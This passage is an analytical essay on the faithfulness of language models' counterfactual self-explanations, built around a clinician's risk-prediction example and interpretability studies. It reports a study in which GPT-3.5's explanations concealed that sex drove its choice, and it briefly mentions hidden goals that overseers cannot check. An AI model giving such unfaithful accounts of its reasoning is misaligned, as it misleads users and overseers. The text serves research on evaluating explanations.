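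A saved copy of a model makes some training counterfactuals easy to check. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 examples of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaves. On prompts where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The old model shows what the retrained one would have been without the extra examples. The questions asked only about present behaviour, so the low match with the old model is not a failure. But researchers could also ask the retrained model what it would have answered without the extra training, and compare its replies with the old model's. Saved copies can't show what a model would have been without a particular document from the middle of pretraining, because researchers would have to repeat all the later training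 without that document.

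## What can an explanation truthfully say when the counterfactual is indeterminate?

Suppose the clinician's model tells her, "I would have said low risk had his pressure been 110." The sentence doesn't specify the wording of the altered prompt, the random draw, or whether "I" means only the present weights, so it may have no single correct answer. Cases like this suggest a general argument against explanations:

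1. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's counterfactuals, that is, what the model would have answered if things had been different.
2. Some of those counterfactuals have no definite answer.
3. An explanation can't match an answer that doesn't exist.
4. So in those cases no explanation could be faithful.

Researchers who test explanations rely on some version of the first step, and sampled replies are good evidence for the second step. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument.

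### How well the steps hold up

Some tests apply the first step very strictly. In one measure that Dhaini and colleagues used, a model edits its own explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, then answers the same question again with the edited explanation in the prompt. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes as intended, and unfaithful otherwise. If the model would change its answer about half the time, the verdict depends on which answer happens to be sampled.

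Other tests don't need a determinate answer for each reply. For the concept edits described earlier, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, sampled 50 replies to each question and compared the shift in the distribution of answers with how often the explanations mentioned the edited concept. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 per cent. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex. These explanations were unfaithful even if there is no fact about what the model would have said on any one occasion.

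The second step is true, but it applies to fewer counterfactuals than it seems to, because a fully specified change to the input has a definite result. The same holds for exact changes inside the network, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out. Counterfactuals lack a definite answer only when they are loosely worded or concern a single sampled reply.

The argument's third step holds only for explanations that give a single answer. An explanation such as "At 110 my answer would depend on how you worded the question" can be accurate. The argument therefore shows only that giving a single answer is wrong in these cases. There are three main proposals for what to say instead, and each has a drawback.

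### Requiring the claim to hold on every reasonable reading

Stalnaker used supervaluation for ordinary counterfactuals, so applying it to a model's explanations extends his view. On this approach, the model's sentence about 110 is true if the model answers "low" under every reasonable wording of the altered prompt. The clinician could then rely on the sentence however she retyped the question.

This rule requires somebody to decide which wordings are reasonable before the test, since otherwise it is easy to exclude the ones that fail. It also treats a claim that holds under 49 of 50 wordings as "indeterminate", the same as one that holds under only one. Testing can't fully confirm a claim unless it covers every reasonable wording. If 50 randomly chosen wordings all give "low", we can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 6 per cent of the rest would give "high".

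The rule also favours vague explanations. "His blood pressure played a part" will be true on more readings than any claim about 110, but it gives the clinician much less information. And if the model samples its replies, almost no claim about a particular reply is true for every possible sample, so the rule is only useful for claims about the model's usual answer or how often it gives each answer.

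### Making it a claim about chances

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a counterfactual about a sampled model is a claim about the distribution of the model's replies to the altered prompt. The reply the clinician actually received gives no further information about that distribution. Anyone can check such a claim by running the altered prompt many times, and someone with access to the source code can get the distribution from one run.

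Beckers contrasts this with the Gumbel method, which has a built-in bias towards replies like the original. He thinks this bias is useful for some purposes but unsuitable for counterfactual explanations, where the aim is to find small changes to the input that produce a clearly different output.

Frequencies also give us a way to score explanations. Hájek reads a plain "would" as "would certainly", so "I would have said low" amounts to giving "low" a probability of 1. We can penalise a stated probability by the square of its distance from what happens on each fresh run, counting "low" as 1 and "high" as 0:

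| True rate of "low" at 110 | Average penalty for "I would have said low" | Average penalty for stating the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Claiming certainty costs almost nothing when the answer is nearly certain, but doubles the penalty when the two answers are equally likely.

The main drawback is that the clinician asked about her own reply and gets an answer about replies in general. Beckers reaches this result by treating the sampling as truly random, as people intend it to be, although the software uses a deterministic procedure. He also concedes that rerunning works only when there are few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions, and not for long free text.

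The frequency of an answer across many wordings also depends on how common each wording is. Suppose the model answers "low" 95 per cent of the time when the prompt is in terse notes and 60 per cent when it is in full sentences. The overall rate is 77.5 per cent if clinicians use the two styles equally often, and 67 per cent if four in five of their prompts are in full sentences. To be honest, an explanation that reports a frequency must also describe the prompts behind it.

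### Describing the mechanism

The remaining proposal rejects the first step. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call an explanation faithful when it gives an internal state the role that the state actually plays in producing the output. Changing the state and observing the output is a separate check that can refute the explanation. They are discussing tools that translate a network's activity into English and don't raise indeterminacy. But their definition suggests an answer to it, which is that the explanation is about the mechanism and counterfactuals are only evidence for or against the explanation.

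*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives good reasons to distinguish causation from counterfactual dependence. One is overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one throw at a time would identify neither throw as a cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle.

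### Chest pain and cholesterol

The same thing can happen to the clinician. Suppose a model predicts high risk whenever a patient has chest pain or high cholesterol, and ignores everything else. A left-handed patient has both, and the model explains that it answered "high" because of his chest pain. A researcher tests this by removing facts from the record:

| Facts removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | High |
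| Chest pain | High |
| High cholesterol | High |
| Left-handedness | High |
| Chest pain and high cholesterol | Low |
| Chest pain and left-handedness | High |
| High cholesterol and left-handedness | High |
| All three | Low |

Removing any single fact doesn't change the model's answer, so a single-change test can't distinguish the chest pain from the left-handedness. The two real causes show up only when both are removed. Each of these counterfactuals has a definite answer. For example, the model would still have said "high" without the chest pain. So the first step of the argument fails even where every counterfactual is determinate, at least if "matching the counterfactuals" means passing single-change tests.

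*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tests faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness measures whether the answer changes when one omits the parts of the input that the explanation cites, and sufficiency measures whether the answer stays the same when one keeps only those parts. Sufficiency does better here because it distinguishes the chest pain from left-handedness. Omitting either one leaves the answer unchanged, but the answer stays the same when one keeps only the chest pain and changes when one keeps only left-handedness. However, if the model said "high" for an almost empty record, any fact would pass the sufficiency test.

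*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same structure in a toy network, where either of two internal units can switch the output on. Explanations that mention only the first unit, only the second, or both can each reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour. Telling them apart requires switching on a single unit when the input would leave both off. For the clinician, the equivalent test is adding chest pain to the record of a patient who has neither condition. When no such test is available, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway is enough, without picking one.

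Real inputs can also be redundant. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the example of a Portuguese request for notifications about calendar events. A model classified it with a probability of 0.9999, and deleting any one word did not change the decision.

Even when removing either of two causes leaves the answer unchanged, an explanation can sometimes report how much each one affects the answer's probability. Mueller notes that causes inside networks often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own, and in 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination inside a large language model. Suppose the score for "high" is 3 points below the score for "low" when a patient has neither condition, and each condition adds 5 points. With both, the probability of "high" is 99.9 per cent. Removing one lowers it to 88 per cent, and removing both lowers it to 5 per cent.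 After a single removal, the answer at temperature 0 is still "high", but its probability falls. This doesn't help if one cause alone already produces the full effect, as in the table.

Otherwise, one has to test combinations. A record with ten facts has 1,023 possible combinations of removals, including 10 single removals and 45 pairs. With 50 replies to each, testing the singles, the pairs and all combinations takes 500, 2,250 and 51,150 runs respectively. Matton and colleagues changed one concept at a time, used 30 questions per dataset, and left changes to several concepts for later work.

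Removing one concept can also change what the rest of the text means, according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026). In one of Matton and colleagues' examples, an edit deleted the ultrasound finding of a mass, but the question still asked what "this" mass had grown from.

### Chains of reasons

Mueller's other problem concerns explanations with several steps. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. This kind of dependence is not transitive, meaning it doesn't always pass along a chain.

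Suppose the clinician remarks that the patient is surely healthy. The remark causes the network to process his cholesterol a second time, which keeps its answer at "high". Each step can then be true in the explanation "I answered 'high' because I rechecked the cholesterol, and I rechecked it because of your remark". But the model would have answered "high" without the remark too, so a reader who joins the two steps will wrongly conclude that the remark made the model say "high".

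Mueller expects most chains inside networks to behave like this, unless all the information has to pass through the middle step. Testing only for effects on the final answer has the opposite fault, because it leaves out how the model reached that answer. An earlier analysis of how Pythia 70M, a small open model, continues numbered lists found a unit for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that unit. Mueller looked for what drove it and found units that detect particular numbers, which feed units that detect lists of numbers and then units that detect increasing sequences.

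Which components seem to matter can also depend on what the researcher holds fixed. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Some components do this, and backup components take over if those fail. When the researchers disturbed each group and let the rest of the network adjust, the backups seemed more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the primary group. When they also held various later components at their original values, the primary group had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

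So describing the mechanism doesn't remove the need for precise suppositions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but giving them the values they had on other capital questions made almost no difference. "Without these neurons" is therefore as unspecific as "had the patient been older", because it leaves open which values the neurons would have instead.

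Mueller considers counterfactual theories of causation good enough for studying networks, provided that researchers interpret them correctly, so he doesn't treat counterfactuals as mere evidence. That seems right, because "the chest pain alone was enough" is a claim about what the model would have answered on an exactly specified record. Knowing the mechanism gives the clinician better counterfactuals but doesn't remove the need for them. Finding the mechanism also usually requires access to the weights. Šekrst and Geld point out that for hidden goals, where an overseer most needs a check, nobody has independent knowledge of the truth to compare the explanation with.

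### Rewriting the sentence about 110

The three proposals work best together. The mechanism matters when someone asks for reasons, and the other two can be used to repair "I would have said low risk had his pressure been 110". The repair below has no published template, and its figures are invented.

The sentence first has to specify what stays the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual output as one produced "while holding all other external factors fixed". For a sampled reply, those factors could include the random draw, which Beckers's account leaves free. Then the sentence needs a range of wordings, a frequency, and a statement of which model it concerns. Suppose a test with 50 ordinary wordings and 20 replies to each produced "low" in 860 of 1,000 replies at 110 and in 270 of 1,000 at 135. The model, or a developer on its behalf,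 could then write:

> If you change only the man's pressure, from 135 to 110, and ask again in a new conversation, I will probably answer "low risk". Across 50 ordinary wordings of the description, I gave that answer 86 per cent of the time at 110 and 27 per cent of the time at 135. This applies to the model you are using now. Another model trained in the same way might answer differently.

Each part of the statement can be made narrower or broader, and the cost of checking varies enormously:

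| What the claim covers | What it takes to check |
|---|---|
| One exact prompt at temperature 0 | One run, or a few to allow for rounding |
| The frequency of "low" for one exact prompt | 100 runs, for a figure within about 7 points |
| The frequency over 50 wordings, at 110 and at 135 | 2,000 runs |
| The highest pressure at which "low" is the usual answer | About 25,000 runs, for every whole number from 110 to 134 |
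| The particular reply the clinician would have received | The sampler's code and a record of its random state, which normally only the operator could have |
| Any model trained in the same way | A full training run for each seed, and then the same tests |

The clinician can check the first three claims with ordinary access to the model. Checking the claim about other models is realistic only for small models or for a short final stage of training, so the rewritten statement leaves it out.

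A model that has not run the test can only estimate these frequencies, and models not trained to predict their own answers have done so poorly. Its explanation should therefore label the figure as an estimate. Precise percentages without a test would mislead the clinician in a new way.

### False explanations and over-precise ones

An explanation is false if it is wrong on every reasonable reading. It is over-precise if it is right on some readings and wrong on others, or if it states one answer when the model gives that answer only some of the time. The model's claim that it would answer "low" at a pressure of 110 would be false if it answered "high" every time under all 50 wordings of the prompt with that pressure. The claim would be over-precise if the model answered "low" under 30 of the wordings and "high" under the other 20.

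Hájek would call both kinds strictly false, but he allows that a claim can be approximately true when the chance is close to 1. How close is close enough can depend on the sentence. If 98 people came to a party, "there were exactly 100" is not acceptable, even to someone who knows it is nearly right. Likewise, "110 would have made it low risk" may be close enough for a clinician who wants to know whether the model gives blood pressure much weight, but not if she is using 110 as a threshold.

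A clinician should discard a false explanation. If the model's explanation cites blood pressure when cholesterol decided the answer, she will misjudge the model on many other patients, and more runs at 110 will only make her more certain that the explanation was wrong. An over-precise explanation often contains a weaker claim that she can keep. If 86 per cent of replies are "low", the claim "lower pressure makes this model more likely to say 'low'" is still well supported, though a single reply will go the other way about one time in seven. If only 52 per cent are "low", "I would have said low" tells her almost nothing about the next reply.

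Claims about the inside of a network can be too precise in the same way. Yavuz also made three small models change their answers to two-step riddles by altering 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of those neurons were each enough to change the answer, so it would have been too precise to say that "the" responsible group had been found. The result shows that there were several ways to change the answer, but it doesn't show that the original answer had several sufficient causes.

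An explanation can also be true but incomplete. *A Removal Based Approach* distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which credit a factor that had no effect. "Because of his chest pain" is incomplete for the patient with two sufficient causes, although a single-change test would mark it as unsound. If the clinician treats his chest pain, the prediction will not drop as she expects, but she would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores chest pain.

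A developer might be tempted to excuse a false explanation as merely too precise, because some rewording would usually make it true. Fixing the list of wordings before the test removes most of that temptation.
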